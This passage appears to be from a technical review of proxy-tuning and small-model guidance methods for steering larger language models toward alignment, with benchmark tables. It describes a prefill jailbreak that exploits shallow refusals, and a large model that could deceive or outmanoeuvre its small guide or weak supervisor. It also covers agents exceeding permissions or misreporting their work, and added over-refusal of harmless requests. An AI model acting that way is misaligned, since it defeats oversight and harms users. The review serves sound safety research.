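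| Test | Base 70B | 7B guide alone | Guided 70B | Directly tuned 70B | Gap closed by the guide alone | Gap closed by the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodexEval | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 25% | 32% |
| DS-1000 | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 | 41% | 28% |
| TriviaQA | 45.2 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 59% | 98% |
| GSM8K | 9.6 | 40.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 53% | 76% |

On programming tests, adding the large model to the small guide raised scores slightly or lowered them. On CodexEval, the pair scored 1.8 points above the guide alone and 18.5 below the directly tuned model. On DS-1000, which uses questions from a programming forum, the pair scored below the guide. With the 13-billion-parameter base model, the pair scored below the guide on both tests, by 3.2 points on CodexEval and 10.8 on DS-1000.

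Liu and colleagues suggest that more general pretraining doesn't help a model that has already specialized in a field. The large model contributes only its difference from the small base model. That difference reflects what a larger model learns from general text, which may do little to improve a specialist's Python. The directly tuned 70B model does so well because it uses its greater capacity to learn from the code itself, and no combination of the other three models can reproduce that training.

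On TriviaQA, by contrast, the large model can already answer many questions that the small one can't, and mainly needs guidance on the expected form of the answers. Proxy-tuning transfers form well. The GSM8K solutions used for training put the final answer after four hash symbols, and more than 99.7% of the guided models' solutions used this format, although only the guide was trained on it.

The quality of the guide also matters. A guide trained on math raised Llama-2-70B's score on GSM8K to 53.9%, compared with 32.0% when Llama-2-7b-chat was the guide. But math needs skill as well as form, and the pair still scored 14 points below the directly tuned model.

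### When the guide is much smaller

*On Giant's Shoulders* shows how much can be lost with a very small guide. It used Llama-2-13B as the large model and guides of 1.1 or 7 billion parameters, mostly trained separately for each task. It compared proxy-tuning, which uses a fixed α, with its own method, Dynamic Logits Fusion, which chooses a new α for every token.

The new method assumes that tuning should change the large model's predictions about as much as it changed the small model's. At each token, it looks for the α that makes

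KL(steered large model ‖ large model) ≈ KL(guide ‖ twin)

and the same with the models in each pair swapped. So if tuning hardly affected the small model's prediction at some point, the large model's prediction hardly changes either. This controls the size of the change but doesn't check whether the change is an improvement.

| Task | Base 13B | 1.1B guide alone | 1.1B guide, fixed α | 1.1B guide, changing α | 7B guide, changing α | Directly tuned 13B |
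|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6.9 | 12.5 | 16.9 | 18.3 | 39.3 | 47.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.1 | 29.0 | 31.5 | 37.1 | 61.6 | 61.9 |
| TriviaQA | 36.4 | 33.7 | 48.7 | 53.8 | 57.1 | 56.4 |
| News summaries | 8.9 | 14.2 | 13.2 | 14.5 | 15.3 | 15.5 |
| MMLU | 51.3 | 37.3 | 39.9 | 48.3 | 57.2 | 57.9 |
| Average (arithmetic) | 29.9 | 25.3 | 30.0 | 34.4 | 46.1 | 47.8 |

The 1.1-billion-parameter guide helped a lot on trivia, where the large model had the facts. On TruthfulQA and MMLU, the large model did worse with the guide than without it. Changing α reduced these losses but didn't eliminate them. With a fixed α, the gains and losses almost canceled out, so the average score was about the same as the base model's.

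The 7-billion-parameter guide did much better. With it, the new method closed 90% of the gap between the base model's score and the directly tuned model's, though the guide alone closed 80%. *On Giant's Shoulders* reports 96.4%, but that figure is the guided score divided by the directly tuned score, and the untouched base model would get 63% by the same measure.

The difference between the reported percentage and the share of the gap closed is larger when several guides, each trained for one task, are combined and tested on all the tasks. The reported figure is 86.3%, but guidance closed only 19% of the gap between the unguided model and direct tuning on all the tasks. The average was 37.9 without guidance, 39.4 with it, and 45.7 with direct tuning. With 1.1-billion-parameter guides, the average fell to 32.6, which is worse than using no guidance.

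### Transferring reasoning

*RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same formula to models that reinforcement learning had made better at reasoning. It starts from the idea that this training mostly makes a model's existing habits, such as checking a result or going back after a mistake, more common. In a test on 50 math solutions written by a trained 32-billion-parameter model, base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters each predicted more than 95% of the tokens when given the preceding ones. If training changes so few tokens, and changes them in similar ways at every size, a small model's changes should also suit a large one.

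The experiments on this used Qwen2.5 models and six sets of math problems. The table gives the average gap closed, calculated from the published scores because one of the published percentages doesn't match the scores beside it.

| Base model | 1.5B guide | 7B guide | 14B guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 45% | | |
| 14B | 37% | 84% | |
| 32B | 27% | 63% | 85% |

Each guide closed less of the gap as the base model grew, and larger guides did much better with the same base model. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that too large a difference in ability may hinder transfer. They also caution that the smallest guide was trained with a different prompt, which probably lowered its results. This doesn't affect the comparison between the 7- and 14-billion-parameter guides.

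The pairs also beat their guides, but not by much. The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 53.7% with the 7-billion-parameter guide, compared with 50.9% for that guide alone. The 14-billion-parameter model trained directly with reinforcement learning averaged 53.5%. Someone with access to that model could run it alone and get almost the same accuracy, without the three models that guidance requires.

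Ouyang and colleagues looked for what determines how well reasoning transfers. At each token, training changes the logit of every word in the vocabulary, and together these changes form a long list of numbers, or vector. To compare the change at one model size, *a*, with the change at another, *b*, they used cosine similarity:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the denominator is the product of their lengths as vectors. The similarity is 1 if training pushed both models in exactly the same direction, 0 if the directions are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The gap closed was larger for pairs with more similar changes.

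The theory of logit arithmetic would predict this, since the method uses the small model's change in place of the large one's. But the evidence comes from at most six combinations of models in one family, and the combinations with more similar changes may simply be those whose models are closer in size. The measure also can't help anyone choose a guide in advance, because calculating it requires knowing how direct tuning would change the large model.

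Results for other models are less complete. An 8-billion-parameter guide raised Llama-3.1-70B from 56.1% to 82.2% on GSM8K, but only from 26.2% to 33.1% on a set of MATH problems and from 0% to 2.8% on AIME 2024. Ouyang and colleagues note that the guide's training included problems from GSM8K and MATH, and they had no directly tuned model for comparison.

### Teaching the guide about the large model

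*Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) tested a larger size gap and a harder kind of transfer. The guide had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned to write long solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. It guided Qwen2.5-32B, which normally writes short solutions. On six tests of math, science and programming, the guide alone averaged 33.1% and the large model alone averaged 35.0%. Together they averaged 42.5%, so each contributed something the other lacked.

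Direct tuning still did far better. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 long solutions averaged 51.7%, and one trained on 800,000 averaged 60.2%. Guidance closed 45% of the gap to the first model and 30% of the gap to the second. The first comparison weakens the case for guidance more, because 1,000 examples is a small training set.

Zhang and colleagues then retrained the guide to account for what the large model could do. They had both models solve the same math problems and collected cases where only one model was right. When the large model was right, they trained the guide to prefer its solution to the guide's own. When the guide was right, they trained it to favor its own solution more strongly. This addresses the problem in the attempt-or-decline example, since the guide no longer learns only from what works for a small model.

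The retrained guide raised the average from 42.5% to 43.5%. Math improved, but programming fell from 54.1% to 52.4%, probably because all the retraining problems were math. Retraining also requires answers from the large model, so the operator has to repeat it for each new large model and loses some of the convenience of a ready-made guide.

A guide doesn't have to be better than the large model to help it. In another of their tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter guide that solved 30.0% of AIME 2024 problems raised a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from 45.8% to 47.5%. The gain is four more correct answers in 240 attempts and could easily be chance, but the weaker guide did no visible harm.

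### Reasoning about images

Xiao, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *ProxyThinker*, used logit arithmetic with models that read images as well as text. They paired three 7-billion-parameter guides, trained to reason with reinforcement learning, with instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-VL models of 32 and 72 billion parameters. They set α to 0.5, half the usual strength.

A weak guide can still improve a larger model. OpenVLThinker-7B solved 25.3% of the problems in MathVision, a set of math problems with pictures. With its guidance, the 32-billion-parameter model improved from 38.4% to 40.8%, slightly above the 40.5% of a directly tuned model. Xiao and colleagues argue that the guide can't have supplied much knowledge of math, so it must have supplied a better way of working.

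The same guide lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's score on MathVision from 38.1% to 36.2%. Two of the three guides also lowered that model's scores on R1-Onevision-Bench, a broader reasoning test, by 1.6 and 1.8 points, though differences this small could be due to chance on a test of 942 questions. The best guide, VL-Rethinker-7B, improved the 72-billion-parameter model on all five tests, but it closed only 24% of the gap on MathVision and at most 63% on any other test.

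No pair improved significantly on MMMU, which tests knowledge of many academic subjects. Direct tuning didn't help much either, and it lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 67.5% to 65.6%. A guide that has learned to check its work can't fix an error when neither model has learned the relevant fact.

Xiao and colleagues also found that a guide's own score can poorly predict how useful it will be. They trained one 2-billion-parameter guide on example answers and another by reinforcement learning, using the same data about spatial relationships. The first guide scored higher alone, 61.0% to 58.4%. But it barely changed a 7-billion-parameter model's score, from 62.7% to 62.5%, while the second guide raised it to 66.3%. The first guide may have learned answers that suited only its own size, and the second may have learned habits that a larger model could use.

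Guidance that is too strong can also hold the large model back. Xiao and colleagues varied the guidance strength, α, from 0.1 to 1.5. Values up to about 1 generally helped the 32-billion-parameter model, but at higher values its score fell toward that of the small guide.

Finally, guidance may narrow the range of solutions a large model tries, as reinforcement learning often does. On a sample of MathVision problems, the guided model did best when each model had one attempt, but the unguided model overtook it when each had many. Ouyang and colleagues found less of this problem. With up to 32 attempts, their guided model solved at least as many problems as the directly tuned one on all six tests, and on some it also beat the base model.

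### When the models learned different things

In several of these results, the pair does worse than its guide alone. *CPT* (2024) reports the same for ordinary proxy-tuning with a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. On tests of common sense, grammar and paraphrasing, the pair scored 0.8 to 2.3 points lower than its guide, a tuned 7-billion-parameter model.

*Improving Proxy Transfer via Intermediate Proxy Tuning* (2026) finds that the small and large models together can also do worse than either alone when they learned substantially different things in pretraining. This may be because the large model doesn't have the faults that tuning corrected in the small one.

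Suppose the task is to label news stories as sports or business, and a story is about sports. The small model's pretraining data contained too many sports stories, so its untuned twin gives "sports" a 90% probability almost regardless of the text. Tuning corrects this bias and lowers the probability to 60%. The large model never had the bias and also gives "sports" 60%.

| | "Sports" | "Business" |
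|---|---|---|
| Large model | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Untuned twin | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Guide | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Large model × (guide ÷ twin) | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| Rescaled | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The small aligned model and the large model would each have chosen the right answer alone, but together they choose the wrong one because the formula applies the small model's correction to a large model that didn't need it.

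Intermediate proxy tuning is meant to prevent this while the small model is still learning. It uses a third model, intermediate between the two, to guide the small model's tuning so that the resulting changes transfer better. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' remedy, it doesn't need access to the large model during training, which matters when a company offers that model only as a remote service. Compared with ordinary proxy-tuning, it improved accuracy on question answering and topic classification by up to 5%, and it reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by up to 6 points. But ordinary proxy-tuning can do worse than either model alone, so an operator would still need to check that the improved pair beats both of its members.

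## Does safety transfer, or only the manner of an aligned assistant?

Guides transfer refusals well. Proxy-tuning eliminated toxic text on ToxiGen, and tests on other harmful requests have found large effects too. But a model can sound like a careful assistant without being dependable, and counting refusals isn't enough to tell the difference. Tests also need to measure what the guide contributed, how many harmless requests the guide and base model refused together, and how well they handled requests whose danger wasn't obvious.

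### Safety scores under Nudging

Fei and colleagues tested safety on just-eval-instruct, a collection of open-ended requests, some of them malicious. GPT-4o rated each response to the malicious requests from 1 to 5. A response scored 5 if it declined or redirected the request, 3 if its intent was unclear, and 1 if it promoted harm or gave dangerous instructions. Nudged models scored far better than base models and about as well as directly tuned ones.

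For this collection, the researchers raised the confidence threshold slightly for Gemma-2 and OLMo, so the guide intervened more readily than on the benchmarks. It still supplied only 5.5% of the tokens for Gemma-2, 15.7% for Llama-2 and 17.9% for OLMo.

The safety rating measures whether a pair declines malicious requests, but not whether it can tell them apart from harmless requests that look similar. If a pair refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer program, the rating doesn't record the mistake. Nudging evidently doesn't refuse everything, because it would then have scored badly for helpfulness on ordinary requests, but mistakes on borderline requests could still go unnoticed.

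### Steering the large model's internal state

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InferAligner*, transfer refusals without using any of the guide's words. Their method changes the target model's activations, the numbers that each layer of a network computes as it processes text:

1. The software records an aligned model's activations at the last token of 64 harmful instructions and 64 harmless questions. In each layer, it subtracts the harmless average from the harmful one, which gives a vector that represents the difference.
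2. It calculates the same kind of vector for the target model.
3. When a user sends a request, the software compares the target's activations with the target's own vector. If the match is close enough, it treats the request as harmful.
4. For harmful requests only, it adds the aligned model's vector to the target's activations while the target writes its answer.

The last step can be written as

new activation = old activation + α × *g* × aligned model's vector

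where *g* is 1 if the request looks harmful and 0 if it doesn't. The strength α was 4 in the main tests.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for finance, medicine and math, and guided each version with Llama-2-7b-chat. They tested with direct requests and with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to classify the answers as harmful or not.

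| | Finance | Medicine | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to direct requests, unguided | 38.4% | 31.6% | 36.8% |
| Harmful answers to direct requests, guided | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Harmful answers to jailbreaks, unguided | 48.2% | 21.4% | 42.2% |
| Harmful answers to jailbreaks, guided | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Harmful answers to jailbreaks, after training on 100 safe examples | 13.4% | 0.6% | 14.0% |
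| Accuracy in the specialist field, unguided | 92.9% | 42.7% | 39.0% |
| Accuracy in the specialist field, guided | 92.9% | 42.7% | 39.0% |

Guidance stopped almost all harmful answers without reducing accuracy. But the guide and the target were the same size, so these results don't show that a small model can do this for a large one. The method adds one model's vector to another's activations, which requires layers of the same width. Models of different sizes usually have layers of different widths.

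How often the method wrongly refuses requests is also unknown. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their accuracy tests use clearly harmless tasks. All the harmful examples were instructions from AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests, and the harmless ones were questions from TruthfulQA, so the software may have learned partly to tell instructions from questions.

They also describe a simpler version for when no aligned model is available. When the software detects a harmful request, it returns a fixed refusal. They report a similar effect, except that the fixed refusal doesn't explain what is wrong with the request. So the software detects harm using the target model's own activations, and the aligned model mainly supplies a better refusal. The aligned model is still useful, because when the researchers steered with the target's own vector instead, they either failed to stop harmful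 answers or got answers that were harmless but unclear and sometimes off the subject.

### Lending refusals to specialist models

*ALIGNBEAM*, from June 2026, tests a small guide on larger models. Fine-tuning a model for a specialist field often weakens its refusals, and the method is intended to restore them using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the guide. The tests covered three specialist models and two base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and all but one of the five had a different vocabulary from the guide.

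The software translates the guide's 50 most likely tokens into the large model's vocabulary and gives the two models equal weight:

mixed score = 0.5 × guide's probability + 0.5 × large model's probability

The method then rescales the scores to add up to 1. By default, it does this only for the first six tokens. It starts three answers this way, lets the large model finish each one alone, and has a small judge choose the safest.

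The table shows results for the base model Llama-3.1-8B. Each score is the share of answers that the benchmark's judge rated safe, and the last column is calculated from the other three.

| Harmful requests | Base 8B | Guided 8B | Directly tuned 8B | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 52.5 | 98.3 | 99.8 | 97% |
| HarmBench, standard | 49.1 | 91.6 | 95.2 | 92% |
| Sorry-Bench | 34.9 | 74.3 | 83.6 | 81% |
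| HarmBench, contextual | 53.2 | 80.7 | 98.4 | 61% |
| WildJailbreak | 21.5 | 30.1 | 62.2 | 21% |

Guidance came close to direct tuning on openly harmful requests. It did much worse on WildJailbreak, which spreads the harmful content over several sentences. With guidance, the finance specialist's share of safe answers on WildJailbreak fell from 43.2% to 41.4%. The paper's discussion calls this an improvement, but its table of unguided scores shows a decline.

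The paper's main results use a simpler measure, which counts an answer as a refusal if it contains one of about 22 phrases, such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "illegal". By this measure, the average refusal rate on AdvBench across the five models rose from 38.1% to 91.5%. In a separate test with the same small guide, Llama-3.1-70B's refusal rate rose from 16.4% to 87.3%.

A phrase count measures the manner of an answer. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct replaced Qwen as the guide, the judge rated 99.6% of AdvBench answers safe, but only 7.1% contained a listed phrase, because Llama declines in different words. The count can also mistake a harmful answer for a refusal. The math specialist sometimes apologized, said that it couldn't help, and then gave the harmful answer anyway. Mixing the models' predictions for 20 tokens instead of six made this less common but didn't eliminate it.

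*ALIGNBEAM* describes the phrase count as conservative, but the phrase count shows a larger gain than the judge. For Llama-3.1-8B on AdvBench, the gain is 77 points by the phrase count and 46 by the judge. They differ mostly because the unguided base model often writes incoherent text, which the judge rates as safe but the phrase count doesn't record as a refusal. The judge's figure is more useful if the aim is to prevent harmful text, and the phrase count is more useful if the aim is to get a proper refusal.

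### The cost, and what the guide contributed

The guide also makes the large model refuse more harmless requests. OR-Bench-Hard contains 855 requests that look risky but are harmless. The table uses the phrase count to compare guidance with several alternatives for Llama-3.1-8B. LlamaGuard is a separate classifier that blocks requests it considers unsafe.

| | AdvBench refused | HarmBench refused | Sorry-Bench refused | Harmless requests refused |
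|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 17.5% | 15.0% | 10.9% | 11.0% |
| Aligned guide | 94.4% | 79.6% | 61.4% | 22.3% |
| Guide's untuned twin | 69.4% | 52.1% | 35.2% | 25.4% |
| Fixed refusal opening, no guide | 97.7% | 82.0% | 63.0% | 23.7% |
| LlamaGuard on requests | 99.4% | 98.2% | 85.5% | 34.5% |

Guidance doubled the share of harmless requests that the model refused. In a separate run of the same model, the share rose less, from 15.1% to 20.2%. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it rose from 8.2% to 30.2%. Compared with LlamaGuard, the guide refused fewer harmless requests but let more harmful ones through. On XSTest, refusals rose from 5.6% to 40.0%, but some of those refusals are correct because the set includes both safe and unsafe requests.

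The fixed opening began every answer with a statement that the model couldn't comply, and the base model then wrote the rest. This produced at least as many refusals as the guide did on all three harmful sets. The count must exclude the opening itself, since otherwise every answer would be a refusal, so the figure for harmless requests probably understates how often a user would see a refusal. Still, the result suggests that a base model can refuse largely on its own once something has established a tone of refusal.

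More surprisingly, the untuned twin, which had no alignment training, produced about two-thirds of the aligned guide's gain on AdvBench. *ALIGNBEAM* attributes this to the search over three answers, but with that search and no later mixed tokens, refusals reached only 30.4%. A more likely explanation is that Qwen's base models already refuse often. Qwen3-8B-Base, for instance, refused 91.9% of AdvBench requests unaided. Alignment training made the guide more effective, but not all the refusals it transferred came from that training.

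The method seems to do little damage to specialist skills, since accuracy fell by only 0.4 points on both math and medical questions. But these tests used a single answer, no judge and a more permissive prompt for the guide, so they don't measure the loss under the settings that produced the refusals. The medical specialist also scored only 13.1% to begin with. Under the default settings, answers took 4.6 to 6.6 times as long as they did from the large model alone.

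### Why refusals transfer so easily

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training in Llama-2 and Gemma models mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. If an answer begins "I cannot", even a base model is likely to continue with a refusal, because refusals usually follow those words. An attacker who can write the first words of the answer can exploit this by starting it with "Sure, here is", which makes a refusal less likely.

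The same property makes refusals easy to transfer, because the guide only has to influence the opening. In *ALIGNBEAM*, mixing three tokens raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusals on AdvBench to 92.7%. Mixing 20 tokens raised them only to 97.3%, while refusals on OR-Bench-Hard rose from 22.7% to 32.4%. Few other behaviors depend so heavily on the first words. The opening of an answer doesn't determine whether the tenth step of a proof is correct or whether a program deletes the wrong files.

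Training can make refusals less shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of a harmful answer. A different order of training gave about three times as much total suppression as standard preference training. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. A guide trained this way could help a large model resist harm later in an answer, but only if the software still consulted the guide at that point. A method that stops after six tokens would lose most of the benefit.

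### Harm the large model writes confidently

Nudging brings in the small aligned model only when the large model is uncertain about the next token, whether or not the text is harmful. A large model that writes dangerous instructions with high confidence therefore gets no guidance.

This is probably a greater risk with specialist models. A base model is often unsure how to begin, which lets the guide write the opening. A model fine-tuned to answer medical questions may be confident from the first word. *ALIGNBEAM* argues that Nudging relies on a tendency toward safety that such fine-tuning has erased, although it didn't test Nudging. Even in base models, uncertainty missed some alignment-related positions in Fei and colleagues' analysis of math problems, and that analysis doesn't show how many it would miss in harmful answers.

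The natural remedy is to consult the guide whether or not the large model is uncertain. Logit arithmetic does this at every token, but a sufficiently confident large model can still outweigh the guide. Suppose it gives 99.9% to the next word of a harmful answer and 0.1% to a word that would begin a refusal. If alignment training made the small model 20 times as likely to choose the refusal relative to the harmful word, the guided probability of refusal is

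(0.001 × 20) / (0.001 × 20 + 0.999) = 2%

Another approach is to check for harm directly, as Wang and colleagues do before the answer begins. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that software could also do this partway through the answer. It found that a model's internal state contains a stronger signal of harm as a harmful answer gets longer, even while the model keeps writing it. The signal is hard to read from the answer's own tokens but becomes clear when the software inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A system could insert that marker at intervals and call the guide if it detected harm. This would answer the objection better than a confidence threshold does, if the signal is also reliable in large models with little or no safety training.

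### Harm the guide doesn't recognize

A small guide may detect a request for a weapon but miss a subtle security flaw in a program. If it can't detect the flaw, it can't be expected to steer the large model away from it. The large model's greater ability then makes the pair less safe, because the large model can produce harmful output that the guide can't detect.

*ALIGNBEAM* tested two Qwen guides of different sizes with the base model Qwen2.5-7B, and the larger guide did better. With a 7-billion-parameter guide, the pair refused 94.6% of HarmBench's standard harmful requests and 41.1% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard. With a 0.5-billion-parameter guide, it refused only 70.7% of the harmful requests but 62.8% of the harmless ones. Making the smaller guide more cautious would not fix this, because it was worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

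However, a guide often needs much less knowledge to recognize a harmful request than to answer it. For example, it can recognize a request for instructions to make a poison without being able to provide them. In a test with 900 harmful medical requests, the general-purpose 3-billion-parameter guide raised the specialized medical model's share of safe answers from 77.3% to 96.8%. The software can also use the large model's knowledge to detect harm and use the guide only for the response, as in Wang and colleagues' method.

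These replies work when the request reveals the danger. They don't help with the flawed program, since asking for a program is harmless. Someone or something still has to recognize the flaw in the answer.

### The guide's own faults

Guidance transfers a guide's faults, such as the wrongful refusals described above, along with its good behavior. Fei and colleagues say that they didn't thoroughly test whether Nudging reduces bias or false statements, and that using it in place of an aligned model might lead to discrimination against some groups. They also note that a badly behaved guide could transfer its bad behavior.

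*To Intervene or Not* makes the related criticism that existing methods apply a guide's suggestions without properly checking whether they are reliable, although its own XSTest scores are too inconsistent to show how much this matters for safety. A guide can even make a well-aligned model less safe. When *ALIGNBEAM* applied its small Qwen guide to the directly tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the share of safe answers on WildJailbreak fell from 62.2% to 52.0%. The size of the effect is uncertain, because one of the paper's tables reports that the guided model refused 35.6% of AdvBench requests and another reports 99.0%.

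One advantage of guidance is that a small model takes less compute to test and replace than a large one. If a guide refuses too many medical questions, the operator can correct it without retraining every model it guides. Logit arithmetic also subtracts the logits of the small model's untuned twin, which largely cancels any bias the small model had before alignment training. Biases from alignment training remain, as do any in the large model. Direct tuning doesn't avoid these problems either, since the people or models that supply its training data are also biased.

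This defense depends on the operator finding the fault. Wrongful refusals are easy to find because a test can count them. Discovering that one group of people gets slightly worse advice than another takes a much more careful test, run on the guide and base model together rather than on the guide alone.

### Weights that stay unaligned

The guide leaves the large model's weights unaligned, so it gives almost no protection once a company publishes them. A company that keeps the weights private still has to make sure every internal tool and test uses the guided version.

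Direct tuning offers less permanent protection than this comparison suggests, however. Earlier research that *ALIGNBEAM* cites found that as few as 100 harmless fine-tuning examples can considerably reduce a model's refusals. One advantage of a guide is that it stays the same when the large model is fine-tuned. *ALIGNBEAM* tested a guide with a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on wealth-management data. On Sorry-Bench, fine-tuning had lowered the model's share of safe answers from 83.6% to 75.7%, and adding the guide raised it to 85.0%. But the guided model also refused 53 of 100 harmless requests, and its share of safe answers on WildJailbreak fell from 81.4% to 62.9%.

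Guidance best suits a service whose operator controls the software and updates the large model often. The operator could also use a guide with a model that has already had safety training, so that a failure of one wouldn't remove all protection. If others can get the weights, a guide is weaker than direct tuning because they can switch it off without any training.

### If the large model has aims of its own

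All of these methods assume that the large model is a passive text predictor, which continues in whatever manner the text so far suggests. This describes most base models reasonably well, but it may not fit a model that developers have trained to pursue goals over many steps.

A large model with aims of its own could continue toward them after the guide had written a few polite words. If it were confident about its plan, Nudging would rarely call the guide. If it wrote several answers for a small model to choose from, it could favor harmful answers that looked good to the small model, which would add to the ordinary problem of over-optimization. The math specialist that apologized and then complied shows that a guide's opening doesn't determine what the large model writes next. This can happen without a hidden aim, because the specialist's training had never shown it what should follow a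 refusal.

*Super(ficial)-alignment* studied whether strong models mislead weak ones during training. It trained strong models on a weak model's labels for harmlessness, sometimes alongside a conflicting goal. The strong models usually became more harmless than their weak teachers. But the study found what it calls deception, in which a strong model behaves well where the weak model has the relevant knowledge and worse where it doesn't. This behavior became more common as the gap in ability between the two models grew.

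The pattern also appeared without a conflicting goal, where it is harder to interpret. A stronger student knows the answers to more of the questions its teacher gets wrong, so it receives more bad labels on subjects it understands. It may just be learning those mistakes. *Super(ficial)-alignment* acknowledges that it can't fully separate this explanation from active deception.

This evidence comes from training, not from inference-time guidance. During training, a strong student can learn how its teacher's labels depend on what the teacher knows. Guidance leaves the large model's weights unchanged, so it can't gradually teach the model to evade the guide, though the model keeps anything it learned earlier. This advantage would disappear if developers later trained the large model on guided answers or on the guide's scores.

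### Refusing a request and staying within limits

The failures that worry developers in 2026 often involve agents, systems that carry out long tasks by running commands and using other software. An agent may cause harm by doing something its user didn't authorize, such as changing files it was only asked to read. Such a failure has little in common with answering a request for a weapon recipe, because the user's request may be entirely proper and each command may look harmless.

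The tests above use single requests and fairly short answers. Nudging limits answers to 512 tokens, and Wang and colleagues limit them to 256. *ALIGNBEAM* used prompts of at most 200 tokens and, in its safety tests, answers of at most 150. It did not test conversations with several turns or attacks designed specifically to defeat it. Fei and colleagues say it is an open question how well Nudging would handle instructions with several sub-tasks or a long text to work from, both of which are common for agents.

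The opening also matters much less in a long task. An agent can begin with a sensible plan and exceed its permissions hours later, so the guide would have to keep working throughout, and even a small error rate would add up. Suppose an unguided agent would exceed its permissions at 100 points in a task. If guidance had an independent 99% chance of preventing each violation, it would prevent all of them in only 37% of such tasks. To do even that well, the guide would have to keep track of what the user had allowed and identify the effect of each command.

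Honesty needs different tests too. TruthfulQA and GPT-4o's factuality ratings check whether statements are true, but a model can make an honest mistake, or say something true to create a false impression. For an agent, a more relevant test would be whether it accurately reports skipping a step or breaking a rule. A guide that makes these reports polite and well organized could make false ones more convincing.

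A small model might still be useful here if, before each command runs, it compared the command with a written list of permissions and blocked anything outside the list. This may be easier than steering a whole answer, because the software can pause at a definite point and the small model only has to judge whether one command is permitted. But approving or blocking actions is a different task, so success at making a large model refuse a harmful request would be little evidence of how well the small model could do it.
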